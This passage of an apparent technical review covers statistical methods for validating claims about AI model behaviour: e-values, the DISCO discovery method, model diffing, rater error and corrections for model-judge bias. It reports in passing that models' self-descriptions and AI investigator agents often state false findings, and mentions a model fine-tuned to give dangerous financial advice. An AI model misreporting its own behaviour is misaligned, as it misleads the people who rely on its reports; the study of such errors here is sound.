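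The rate is an average over many uses of the procedure. A rate of 10% could mean that every list is 10% false, or that nine lists are entirely correct and the tenth is entirely false. The rate also applies only to the claims that the checker corrects together. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), a comparison of human and model writing, applies the procedure separately to groups of 20 tests, one group for each combination of three prompt levels and six models. If the 18 groups were independent and there were no real differences, the chance of a false finding in at least one group would be 60%. Anyone who reads the results of such groups as one list should correct all the tests together.

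### Evidence as winnings

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and only some kinds of correlation, and claims about one dataset are often correlated in complicated ways. A checker using p-values also can't look at the results and then decide whether to read more items. *E-values* solve both problems.

An e-value is a number, zero or higher, whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It is like the money left after betting one dollar against the null hypothesis at fair odds. If the null hypothesis is true, the bettor can't expect to make money, so a large sum is evidence against it. Under the null hypothesis, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 5%, however often the bettor checks the total.

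Madras and colleagues convert p-values to e-values with the formula $E = \kappa p^{\kappa-1}$, where they choose $\kappa$ between 0 and 1 beforehand. With $\kappa = 0.5$ this is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. If two separate batches of items each give a p-value of 0.01, the checker multiplies the two e-values and gets 25.

The *e-BH* procedure does for e-values what Benjamini–Hochberg does for p-values. For $K$ claims and a target rate $\alpha$:

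1. Sort the e-values from largest to smallest.
2. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value is at least $K/(\alpha k)$.
3. Accept the top $k$ claims.

With 60 claims and a target of 10%, accepting a single claim requires an e-value of at least 600, and accepting ten requires e-values of at least 60. The guarantee holds under any correlation between the claims, but it requires strong evidence. With $\kappa = 0.5$, an e-value of 60 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.00007, while Benjamini–Hochberg with the same target would accept ten claims with p-values up to 0.017. Madras and colleagues partly offset this strictness with a "boosted" version that scales the e-values up as far as the guarantee allows.

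### How often AI investigators are wrong

Madras and colleagues used these tools to measure how many of the patterns reported by AI investigators are real. They define *behaviour discovery* as finding patterns in a target model's behaviour using at most $B$ queries. A discovery algorithm must return a list of null hypotheses that it rejects, such as "at least 40% of the cats the model draws in kitchens are orange". Each item in the dataset is a query and the model's output, so the dataset grows as the investigator works.

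The experiments tested five existing methods, none of which runs a statistical test. The simplest is to ask the target model to describe its own behaviour. Others spread queries evenly over fixed categories or look for edge cases. The most elaborate is an "investigator agent", which logs the results and uses them to choose further queries. The five tasks included finding dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and finding prompts for which an image model draws unusually many right-handed people.

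Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so Madras and colleagues retested every finding on 100 fresh queries. They estimated the share of false findings mainly with Storey's method, which doubles the number of p-values above 0.5 to estimate how many claims are false. This works because the p-values of false claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half exceed 0.5, while those of true claims rarely do. The method overcounts when a claim is the reverse of the truth, but counting the findings that failed a 5% test gave similar results on average.

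The false discovery rates were often between 0.4 and 0.95. On the text tasks, asking the model about itself had the highest rate, at 0.93. According to one self-report, an image model would often fail to mirror dense patterns such as complex Chinese characters, but it succeeded 99 times out of 100 in the retest. The investigator agent made a similar claim about Chinese characters, and in that retest the model succeeded 95 times out of 100.

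The false discovery rates also varied too much for a user to guess them. On the recipe task, the method that looks for edge cases had a rate of 0.08 when Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran it and 0.83 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did.

Madras and colleagues then wrapped each method in e-BH. Each method used half its queries to propose hypotheses and the other half to test them on new outputs, and e-BH selected which to keep. This brought the false discovery rates close to or below the target of 0.1, but reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average. Having only half as many queries for exploring probably contributed to the loss, as did e-BH's requirement for strong evidence.

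### How DISCO finds more

Part of that strictness is avoidable. E-BH needs the number of hypotheses $K$ in advance, so an investigator that allows for 60 hypotheses but tests only 20 faces a standard three times higher than necessary. It can't use the final count instead, because that count may depend on the results. If an early false hypothesis scored well by chance, the investigator could stop proposing others, and the smaller count would make the false hypothesis easier to accept.

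DISCO, the method Madras and colleagues propose, makes the final count usable by limiting what the investigator sees. It repeats these steps until the queries run out.

1. A language model chooses a hypothesis, either a new one or one already under test.
2. If the hypothesis is new, the system fixes the statistical test before generating any queries.
3. A separate call to a language model writes a batch of queries, and the target model answers them.
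4. The system computes a p-value, converts it to an e-value and multiplies it into the hypothesis's running total.
5. It stops testing a hypothesis when the total reaches 50, falls below 0.99 or has grown through three batches.

The model that chooses hypotheses receives only a rating of the evidence for each one (weak, moderate or strong), not the target's answers. This limits how much luck can affect the count, and simulations of false hypotheses show how large the remaining effect is. DISCO adjusts the target rate accordingly and runs e-BH with the number of hypotheses it actually tested. In these experiments, the guarantee held with a probability of about 97% on average.

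The table shows the average number of findings per run, and how many of them passed the retest at the 5% level.

| Method | Text tasks: reported | Text tasks: confirmed | Image tasks: reported | Image tasks: confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 7.5 | 4.0 | 8.1 | 3.5 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Batch-by-batch search with $K$ fixed in advance | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
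| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Accepting any hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10 | 8.4 | 7.9 | 6.1 | 5.9 |

DISCO reported about as many findings as the unprotected investigator agent, but nearly all of them held up. One confirmed finding was that an image model draws more orange cats when the prompt describes a gentle cat than when it describes an aggressive one. Hiding the answers did no visible harm. On the text tasks, the version with coarse labels confirmed 8.9 findings, compared with 5.3 for a variant that showed the hypothesis-chooser the exact evidence and had a weaker guarantee.

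DISCO didn't do best on every task. On a task about completing symmetrical patterns, it confirmed about one finding per run, while the investigator agent confirmed about two, in addition to its false findings.

The last row of the table shows why a method should not be judged by its observed error rate. Accepting every hypothesis whose e-value reaches 10 does not control the false discovery rate, but the observed rate on the real models was only about 1% because enough of the proposed hypotheses were true. In simulations with few real patterns, the same rule exceeded the target rate.

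### Side effects of changing a model

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, apply held-out testing and Benjamini–Hochberg to the closely related problem of finding how a modification has changed a language model's behaviour. The original and modified models answer the same prompts, which the researchers group by subject into "contexts". Within each context, they split the data by prompt, keeping all answers to one prompt on the same side. Otherwise the held-out side could contain near copies of answers the describer had seen.

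For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each version and writes one description of the difference. A cheaper model then sees the description and one held-out prompt with its answer, but not which version wrote the answer, and scores how well the answer fits each version. The measure of success is the AUC, the probability that a random answer from the first version scores higher on this scale than a random answer from the second. Guessing gives 0.5, and a yes-or-no predicate that holds for 20 percentage points more of the first version's answers than the second's would give 0.6. The researchers compute a p-value for each description and use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate at 5%. The process costs about 9 cents per description.

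They first tested the method on known changes by instructing a model to answer as one of 36 personas, such as a Buddhist or a person interested in music. For each persona they used prompts about the other 35, and they repeated the experiment four times. In every run, a model judge found at least one description that identified the assigned persona. The judge agreed with two human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. On average, 65% of the contexts produced a matching description. The rate ranged from 88% for wanting to influence the world to 10% for opposing LGBTQ rights, a persona that the model rarely acted out.

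The three real changes were less obvious. In the first, developers trained a small Llama model on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In the second, the researchers edited ten facts in a model's weights. In the third, developers trained a model to forget Harry Potter. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs.

| Change to the model | Prompts about values and personality (135 descriptions) | Unfinished sentences from Wikipedia (50) | Questions that invite misconceptions (15) |
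|---|---|---|---|
| Training on reasoning | 108 | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37.3 | 12.7 |
| Forgetting Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

After ten facts were edited, the model often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, whatever the prompt was about, even though the edits should have had little effect on anything else. One of the edits had inserted Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the answer to an unrelated question, which makes this finding more credible than its p-value alone would. A standard test of yes-or-no answers showed almost no change in the model's personality.

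The zero in the bottom row is evidence that the method doesn't invent differences. GPT-5 wrote 135 descriptions of how the two versions differed, as instructed, and the test rejected all of them. The zero is weaker evidence that the versions behaved alike. With 400 judgments per description, the first description to pass would need an AUC of about 0.6, so the test would miss most gaps well below 20 points. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would be a cleaner test for invented differences, because any difference found would be false.

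### Significant, large and important

The ten descriptions that passed for the Harry Potter model had an average AUC of 0.588. This is probably too high, even though the answers were held out, because descriptions whose measured AUC was high by chance were more likely to pass. A description needed an AUC of about 0.57 to pass. One with a true AUC of 0.55 (a gap of 10 points) would pass about one time in four, and its measured AUC would then average about 0.59 (a gap of 17 or 18 points). An unbiased estimate of the gap requires a third set of items, used neither to write the description nor to decide whether it passes.

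A p-value doesn't measure size either, and a single measure of size can hide a lot. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* therefore separates three quantities. The *acceptance rate* is the share of descriptions that a model judge supports on the same data that produced them. It can expose a careless describer, but it can't show that a description holds for anything new. The other two come from 500 held-out prompts. *Frequency* is the share of prompts for which the judge finds the behaviour more strongly in one model's answer than in the other's. *Accuracy* is the share of those cases in which it is the model that the description names. If frequency is $f$ and accuracy is $a$, the net difference between the models is

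$$f\,(2a-1).$$

A net difference of 0.1 can come from a behaviour that appears in 10% of cases and always points to the right model, or from one that appears in every case and points to the right model 55% of the time.

The distinction mattered for a model trained on risky financial advice. The description "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful" had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4% (17 of 500 prompts). If the direction of each difference were random, all 17 would match the description about once in 130,000 tries, so the difference is highly significant but small. The same model also gave shorter answers, with a frequency of 83% and an accuracy of 94%. That difference is about twenty times larger, but most people would care more about the dangerous advice.

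### Descriptions that pass for the wrong reason

Nearly all the descriptions in the persona experiment passed the test, including the roughly one-third that did not identify the persona. Those had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the descriptions that did identify it. The descriptions that missed the persona still described real differences between the two versions, so they weren't false discoveries in the statistical sense. According to Pope and colleagues, they typically named related but less specific traits. For example, the unmodified model sometimes says that it has no personal opinions, so "speaks with personal conviction" could separate the two versions whichever persona the researchers had injected.

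The same thing happens with ordinary predicates. Suppose 6% of reports on drug A and 2% of those on drug B mention paranoia. Half of these also mention insomnia, as do 10% of all other reports on either drug. Insomnia appears in 12.4% of reports on drug A and 10.8% of those on drug B. The description "mentions insomnia more often" is therefore true of drug A, and with enough reports it will pass any test. But among reports that don't mention paranoia, insomnia is equally common on both drugs. Comparing the drugs within that group would show the doctor that the difference comes entirely from the reports that mention paranoia.

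Long descriptions make this worse. Because the judge only has to guess which version wrote an answer, a description can pass because of one correct clue even if several others are wrong. One description that passed for the Harry Potter model contrasted one version's interest in the video game Guitar Hero with the other's interest in Korean pop. This reads like a summary of the particular answers that GPT-5 happened to see. The description's AUC was 0.57 in the context it came from and 0.52 elsewhere. Pope and colleagues warn that passing doesn't make every clause accurate. They also have a model condense the accepted descriptions into readable themes, but they don't test the themes. A user who plans to act on a single clause or theme should first test it as a separate predicate.

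A description can also be correct and reflect a large difference, yet miss the behavior a model was trained to have. The experiments in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* included a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Both methods correctly reported that it gave shorter and less detailed answers, but neither found the assumption. Only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were well suited to revealing it, and even on those the trained model assumed a female user no more often than the original did. Correcting for multiple tests could not have helped, because the difference was practically absent from the data.

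### What the correction takes for granted

Benjamini–Hochberg and e-BH limit only the false findings caused by chance, and only if each p-value or e-value is valid. Suppose a checker can identify which drug each report concerns and wrongly marks an extra 3% of the reports on drug A as matching, whatever the predicate. With 5,000 reports on each drug and predicates true of 5% of them, this bias adds about six standard errors to the measured difference between the drugs. All 60 false claims would have p-values near one in a billion, and both procedures would accept them all.

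The DISCO experiments contain a milder case. On the task about right-handed people, four of the five existing methods still had false discovery rates between 0.17 and 0.29 after e-BH, above the target of 0.1. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were not stated in a form that a test could properly check. DISCO's own low rates depend partly on the judge. The same AI agent ran both the search and the retests, though the retests used fresh queries and no memory of the search. Fresh queries guard against chance results, but an agent that consistently misreads which hand a person in a picture is using will make the same mistake in the retests.

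## Studies of human raters judging single items

Research on neurons in image models has measured how often human checkers misjudge items and how much their judgments cost. A neuron is a unit of a neural network that produces a number, its activation, for every image the network processes. Describing a neuron as responding to lizards means comparing two sets of images. The images that activate it strongly should show lizards, and the rest should not.

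### Why the strongest examples test only half of a description

Researchers often test a description of a neuron by showing raters the images that activate the neuron most and asking whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows what this test misses, using the example of a neuron that responds only to pets and a collection of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

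| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 67% | 100% |
| "cat" | 33% | 100% |
| "pet" | 100% | 100% |
| "animal" | 100% | 50% |

Raters who see only the two dogs and the cat will give "animal" a perfect score. They are measuring how often the description fits one dataset without checking the other. Similarly, a doctor might confirm that 6% of reports on drug A mention paranoia without reading any reports on drug B.

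Real descriptions also have this problem. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) found that features stayed inactive on many texts that people could not distinguish from texts that activate them. A language model wrote new texts to match those that activate a feature. Human raters then compared some of the new texts with known examples, without knowing whether the new texts had activated the feature. They rated 83% of the texts that activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the examples, and gave the same rating to 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate it.

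Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also tested 18 scores for how well a description matches a neuron. In one test, they deleted a random half of the list of images that fit the correct description, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they doubled the original list by adding random images, to imitate a description that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. The table shows how often some of the scores fell noticeably for real neurons.

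| Score | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activating images that fit | 99% | 0% |
| Share of fitting images that activate | 46% | over 99% |
| Accuracy over all images | 24% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% |
| Correlation, half strongest and half random images | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation over all images | 99% | over 99% |
| $F_1$ | 94% | over 99% |

Only five of the 18 scores, including correlation and $F_1$, passed both tests. Accuracy failed because most images neither activate the neuron nor fit the description, so they dominate the score. Adding random images to those that activate the neuron most strongly did not help enough, because the strongly activating images still made up half of the images tested.

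The failure of balanced accuracy matters for any comparison of datasets, because this score equals $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 V$, where $V$ is the gap in the described property's prevalence between activating and other images. Suppose a neuron responds to 10 of 10,000 images. A description that fits exactly those 10 has a gap of 100 points. A broader description that also fits 10 other images has a gap of 99.9 points, although half the images it selects are wrong. The gap correctly measures how much more common a property is in one dataset, but when that dataset is much smaller than the other, a large gap doesn't show that the property is found mainly there.

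### One second per image

Oikarinen and colleagues chose correlation for their crowd study, so they needed judgments on images of every kind. Each page showed raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, a description and 15 images, and they selected the images that fit. A page took about 15 seconds and cost six cents, or 0.4 cents an image. With three raters for each image, the cost per image was about a thirtieth of what D5's crowd ratings cost per text. Even so, rating all 50,000 images in the collection would cost about $600 for a single description. Importance sampling reduced the number of ratings needed about 30-fold.

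A second per image is enough only for a simple question. Raters were instructed to look up what a ground beetle was if they didn't know, which leaves little time for the images. Oikarinen and colleagues acknowledge that using non-experts may favour simple descriptions over ones that require specialist knowledge.

More detailed judgments take far longer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants worked out the concept each neuron responded to from five images, then scored 16 parts of each test image. This took them 25 minutes on average for two neurons, even though the concepts, tree branches and bodies of water, were familiar.

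### When most of the positives are wrong

Oikarinen and colleagues compared the crowdworkers' ratings with the image collection's own labels for five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and found that the crowdworkers were wrong 13% of the time. Some of these errors may come from the labels, since the collection gives each image only one label and a picture can show several things. The error rate could easily be higher for vaguer concepts.

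An error rate of 13% matters most when the property is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show a lizard, and a rater errs 13% of the time in both directions. The rater marks 87 of the 100 lizard images, but also marks 1,287 of the other 9,900. About 94% of the marked images are therefore wrong, and the prevalence appears to be 13.7% instead of 1%.

Asking more people helps if their errors are independent. When every rater says yes, the chance that the image really shows a lizard is:

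| Raters, all saying yes | Chance that the image shows a lizard |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 31% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 95% |

A majority vote is less strict. The majority of three raters is wrong on only 4.6% of images, but 83% of the images it marks as lizards are not lizards. With nine raters, that share is about 23%. Real raters will probably do worse, because their errors are not independent. If one person mistakes a salamander for a lizard, others probably will too.

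The 94% figure also depends on equal error rates in both directions. If raters missed 13% of lizards but wrongly marked only 1% of other images, about half of the marked images would be wrong. For a rare property, researchers should therefore measure the two error rates separately, and measure the false positive rate especially carefully.

If a checker mislabels 13% of the reports that mention paranoia and 13% of those that don't, the prevalences of 6% and 2% would appear as 17.4% and 14.5%. A side effect three times as common on drug A would then look only 1.2 times as common. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 2,400 reports on each drug, compared with 373 with a perfect checker.

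### Pooling the ratings

A majority vote ignores how likely the image was to show a lizard in the first place. Bayes' rule takes this into account. Let $\pi$ be that initial probability, $\eta$ the error rate, and $y$ and $n$ the numbers of yes and no answers. Then

$$P(\text{lizard}) = \frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{n}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\,\eta^{n} + (1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{n}}.$$

With $\eta = 0.13$, each yes multiplies the odds by about 6.7, and each no divides them by the same amount.

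When Oikarinen and colleagues used the same initial probability of 1% for every image, this method did about as well as a majority vote. They reduced the cost a further five-fold only when they took the initial probability from SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a phrase. Most of the saving therefore comes from combining the model's scores with the human answers. Two yes answers raise the probability to 95% for an image that starts at 30% based on its SigLIP score, but only to about 4% for one that starts at 0.1%.

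The final design used two raters for each of 90 images, at a cost of 72 cents per description, or $720 for 1,000 descriptions. Reaching similar accuracy without the two savings would have cost an estimated $108,000, and rating every image for all 1,000 descriptions would have cost about $600,000. In the test on clear concepts, a budget the size of the final design's gave correlations that were off by about 12% on average, or 16% without SigLIP's estimates.

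The best of the five description methods had an average correlation of 0.19 with the neurons' activations. It used SigLIP to write its descriptions, so pooling with SigLIP could have favoured it, but it also came first when the pooling excluded SigLIP. Two recent methods based on large language models averaged about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these methods write overly specific descriptions because they use only the strongest examples.

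### Predicates with more than one correct reading

Whether a patient's report "is optimistic" may have no single correct answer, unlike whether an image shows a lizard, so two raters may disagree about it without either being wrong. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), people judged whether the images in a group shared meaning, appearance, both or neither. Individual raters chose the majority's label 65% of the time. When the researchers split the raters into two halves, the halves had the same majority label in only 57% of splits.

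Raters can reach very different results even on checks that seem factual. In *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), two students checked the same 198 answers that a language model had given about extracts from financial reports. One student judged 79% of the answers completely correct, and the other judged 92% completely correct. The paper's overall accuracy figure of 73% is probably the share that both students accepted. If so, they agreed on about 75% of the answers, including those both rejected. That is almost exactly the agreement expected if each had accepted answers at random at their own rate.

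*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) separates three causes of disagreement between raters. Raters may interpret the item or the question differently. A rater may find both yes and no reasonable but have to pick one. A rater may also slip, and only this third cause is an error in the ordinary sense.

If raters must answer yes or no and half of them call a report optimistic, they may be divided between two firm opinions, or they may all think that either answer is defensible. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced answers can't distinguish such cases, even if nobody makes a mistake. They propose letting raters select every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option defined as "both answers are reasonable". In their simulations, one rating per item with a complete set of options was as useful for choosing a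 model judge as three ratings per item with an incomplete set.

How researchers combine the answers can also change a finding. Suppose every report on drug A seems optimistic to 55% of raters, and every report on drug B to 45%. Averaging the answers gives a gap of 10 points, while taking the majority of three raters gives a gap of about 15. With a very large panel, the majority vote marks every report on drug A as optimistic and none on drug B, so the gap is 100 points. Adding raters doesn't bring the majority vote closer to the average, because the average measures the share of raters who find a report optimistic, while the majority vote records only whether that share exceeds half. Researchers should therefore publish the share of raters who said yes to each item along with the final labels.

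Public data on toxic online comments combine the ratings "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one label. Guerdan and colleagues show that the estimated prevalence of toxicity depends on how many raters in this combined group would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer, which the data don't record.

### Agreement and quality

Raters can agree and still be wrong. For example, two people who never mark anything as a lizard agree perfectly but miss every lizard. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026) tested how far agreement with human raters can stand in for quality. Three trained people and five language models labelled messages that teachers had sent to an AI service. They used 72 codes (predicates such as "unit planning") and could give a message more than one.

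A typical message received about two codes, so two raters who chose entirely different pairs would still agree on 68 of the 72 codes, or 94%. Liu and colleagues therefore used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of codes both raters chose by the number at least one chose. It averaged 0.52 between two people and 0.30 between a person and a model, so by the usual standard the models did much worse than people.

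An education researcher who had not taken part in the labelling then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. Of the comparisons between a person's codes and a model's, 515 had a clear winner, and the researcher preferred the person's codes in 51.5% of those. The 95% interval for this share is 47% to 56%, so a large overall advantage for either side is unlikely.

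The two results may differ partly because the three people had trained together. They completed three rounds of practice, discussed difficult cases and wrote shared rules, which would make their answers more similar whether or not the rules were good. The models also agreed with one another more than with the people.

The expert's preferences varied by code. The human raters agreed fairly well on when a message concerned skills in English language arts, with a similarity of 0.48. When only one of the two sets included this code, the expert preferred that set 61% of the time if it came from a model and 30% if it came from a person. Liu and colleagues conclude that the human raters shared an overly narrow reading of the code. For "tiered scaffolding", which means adapting support to students' levels, the pattern reversed, with 86% for people and 27% for models. These percentages are rough because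 the typical code appeared in only 18 such comparisons. The expert also chose between whole sets, so other codes in a set could have determined the choice.

Individual models' win rates also differed from the average. Claude Opus 4.8 won 59% of its comparisons with people, and Claude Haiku 4.5 won 37%. Neither result would be significant at the 5% level after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the five models, but a ranking based on all the comparisons placed GPT-4o clearly below every human rater.

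The result also depends on one expert, and another might have sided with the human raters. The expert's preferences can't show how often either side was right, because the better of two code sets may still contain mistakes. The study is good evidence that low agreement with human raters doesn't prove poor work, but much weaker evidence that the models and people worked equally well.

### When people choose which items to open

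Unlike a blinded expert with a prepared set of comparisons, a user who receives a finding may open whatever items they like. The closest evidence on such users, from studies of people checking AI answers and analyses, suggests that many would open nothing. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed the browsing of 900 people in the US for a month. When they visited one of Google's AI summaries, they clicked on a cited source only about 1% of the time. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), users of AI chatbots rarely checked the references either. ChatGPT's users checked most often, with rates of about 22% for hovering over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. A doctor choosing between drugs has more reason to check, but opening enough reports takes much more work than clicking a link.

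People who do check an AI's work often rely on the AI's own account of it. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for checking an AI's answers: the full source document, passages retrieved from it, and explanations written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both made checking faster, but the explanations led people to trust the answers more and miss more of the wrong ones. In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2023), one analyst looked through the original data and used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the result should be. The analyst accepted the AI's result because it matched this expectation, but both were wrong.

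The choice of items can also make a check ineffective. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) describes the "positive test strategy", in which people examine cases that they expect to confirm their hypothesis. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) notes that this strategy can still refute a hypothesis that is broader than the truth. If a neuron responds to pets, someone who thinks it responds to all animals will discover the error by trying a bear, but someone who thinks it responds only to dogs could keep trying dogs without ever discovering that it also responds to cats. Searching for confirming cases can neither support nor refute a claim about prevalence.

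*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) shows that a selected set of images can lead people to describe a pattern that does not hold for other images. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 images and described the kind of image on which an object-recognition model fails, such as "broccoli on pizza". Software had selected most of the groups for containing many similar failures, and the rest were random failures. The researchers then looked for other images that fit each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. Of the 136 descriptions they could test, only 70 (51%) identified a kind of image on which the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate than usual.

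Fitting the images on the screen well did not make a description more likely to be correct. Of all descriptions of the software's groups, 61% were correct, compared with 60% of those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images. The software looks for failures, so it can show many images of broccoli on pizza that the model failed to recognise, even if the model recognises most broccoli on pizza. Three students who saw the same group gave equivalent descriptions only 25% of the time.

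The students could not open any other images, though several wanted to, including one who wanted to retrieve more from the dataset to see how good the description was. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should search for images that contradict the user's description. This would help users find mistakes, but measuring how often a description fails still requires a random sample of the images that fit it.

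## Using a model to judge the items, and correcting its errors

A model judge can label every item in a dataset, which removes sampling error. But labelling more items doesn't reduce the judge's own errors.

Suppose a describer reports that 30% of a company's 20,000 chatbot conversations "ask for medical advice". A model judge reads all of them and marks 6,000, or 30%, as doing so. If the judge mislabels one in ten of the conversations that ask for medical advice and one in ten of those that don't, the true share is 25%, and taking its labels as correct would wrongly confirm the claim.

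### Two kinds of error

The judge's *sensitivity*, $q_1$, is the share of true cases that it marks. Its *specificity*, $q_0$, is the share of all other items that it correctly leaves unmarked. If both are 90% and 5,000 conversations really ask for medical advice, the labels come out like this:

| | Judge marks it | Judge doesn't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for medical advice | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 |
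| Doesn't ask | 1,500 | 13,500 | 15,000 |
| Total | 6,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 |

The two kinds of error don't cancel, because three times as many conversations can be falsely marked as can be missed. With equal error rates, they cancel only when the prevalence is 50%, and the judge overstates lower prevalences and understates higher ones. It would report a true prevalence of 2% as 11.6%, and one of 90% as 82%. It judges 90% of the conversations correctly in every case, so its accuracy alone doesn't show how far off the count is.

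### The misclassification correction

Let $\theta$ be the true prevalence and $p$ the share that the judge marks. The marked items are the true cases it catches plus the other items it marks wrongly:

$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1} = \frac{0.30 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 0.25.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the marks that the judge would make if no item had the property. A judge with a specificity of 70% would mark 30% of a dataset that contained no medical questions, and the formula would correct that estimate to zero. The denominator measures how much more often the judge marks items with the property than items without it. If it is zero, the labels contain no information about the prevalence.

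Nobody knows $q_0$ and $q_1$ exactly, so they have to be estimated from items that have reference labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the confidence interval. If the judge labels $n$ items, and the reference-labelled items include $m_1$ with the property and $m_0$ without it, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

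$$\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

A random sample of 400 conversations would typically contain 100 where the user asks for medical advice and 300 where they don't. The margin of error is then 3.8 percentage points. With this many model labels, the first term is almost zero, and only more reference labels can narrow the interval.

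Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 judged items and 200 reference labels. The ordinary confidence interval around the judge's raw count almost never contained the true prevalence, except at a few prevalences where the judge's errors happened to cancel out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time, as intended.

### Prediction-powered inference

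Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs only the judge's average error. Write $\hat Y$ for the judge's answer on an item and $Y$ for the reference label, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. The error $\hat Y - Y$ is 1 for a false mark, −1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. Since the truth is always the judge's answer minus its error, the same holds for averages. PPI takes the first average from the whole dataset and the second from $m$ randomly chosen items with reference labels:

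$$\hat\theta = p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j).$$

In a typical sample of 400 conversations, the judge marks 120 (30%) and people mark 100 (25%), so the judge's average error is 5 percentage points. Subtracting that error from the judge's 30% gives a corrected rate of 25%.

The estimate is more precise than one from the 400 labels alone because the judge's errors vary less than the labels do. The labels are 1 for a quarter of conversations and 0 for the rest, so their variance is 0.1875. The judge's error is 0 for nine conversations in ten, and its variance is 0.0975. The margin of error is therefore 3.1 points, compared with 4.2 from the labels alone.

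A tuned version, often called PPI++, decides how far to rely on the judge:

$$\hat\theta = \bar Y + \lambda\,(p - \bar p_m),$$

where $\bar Y$ is the share of the sample that people mark and $\bar p_m$ the share of the same sample that the judge marks. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and $\lambda = 0$ ignores the judge. Suppose that by bad luck the judge marks 33% of the sample instead of 30%. The sample then probably contains too many true cases as well, so the estimate should come down. The best $\lambda$ is close to the difference between the prevalence among marked items and the prevalence among unmarked ones. Here those are 75% and 3.6%, so $\lambda$ is about 0.7 and the estimate falls by about 2 points. Tuning narrows the margin to 2.8 points.

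### Choosing between the two corrections

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the misclassification correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. For yes-or-no labels, they also proved that tuned PPI does at least as well as any other method in a very broad class. The misclassification correction does worse because it uses the reference labels only to measure the judge's error rates, and not to estimate the prevalence directly. It then divides by $q_0 + q_1 - 1$, which magnifies every error when the judge is weak. When $q_0$ and $q_1$ were both 60%, its intervals were about ten times as wide as those of tuned PPI.

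They also tested the methods on people's votes between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three rival models, using GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges' sensitivity and specificity added up to between 1.14 and 1.46, where 1 is guessing and 2 is perfect. With reference labels for a tenth of the 414 to 494 votes on each pair, the misclassification correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, too wide to tell much about a win rate. Tuned PPI gave intervals 27 to 30 points wide. The ordinary formula would give about 23 to 26 points from those 41 to 49 human votes alone, so using judges this weak did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

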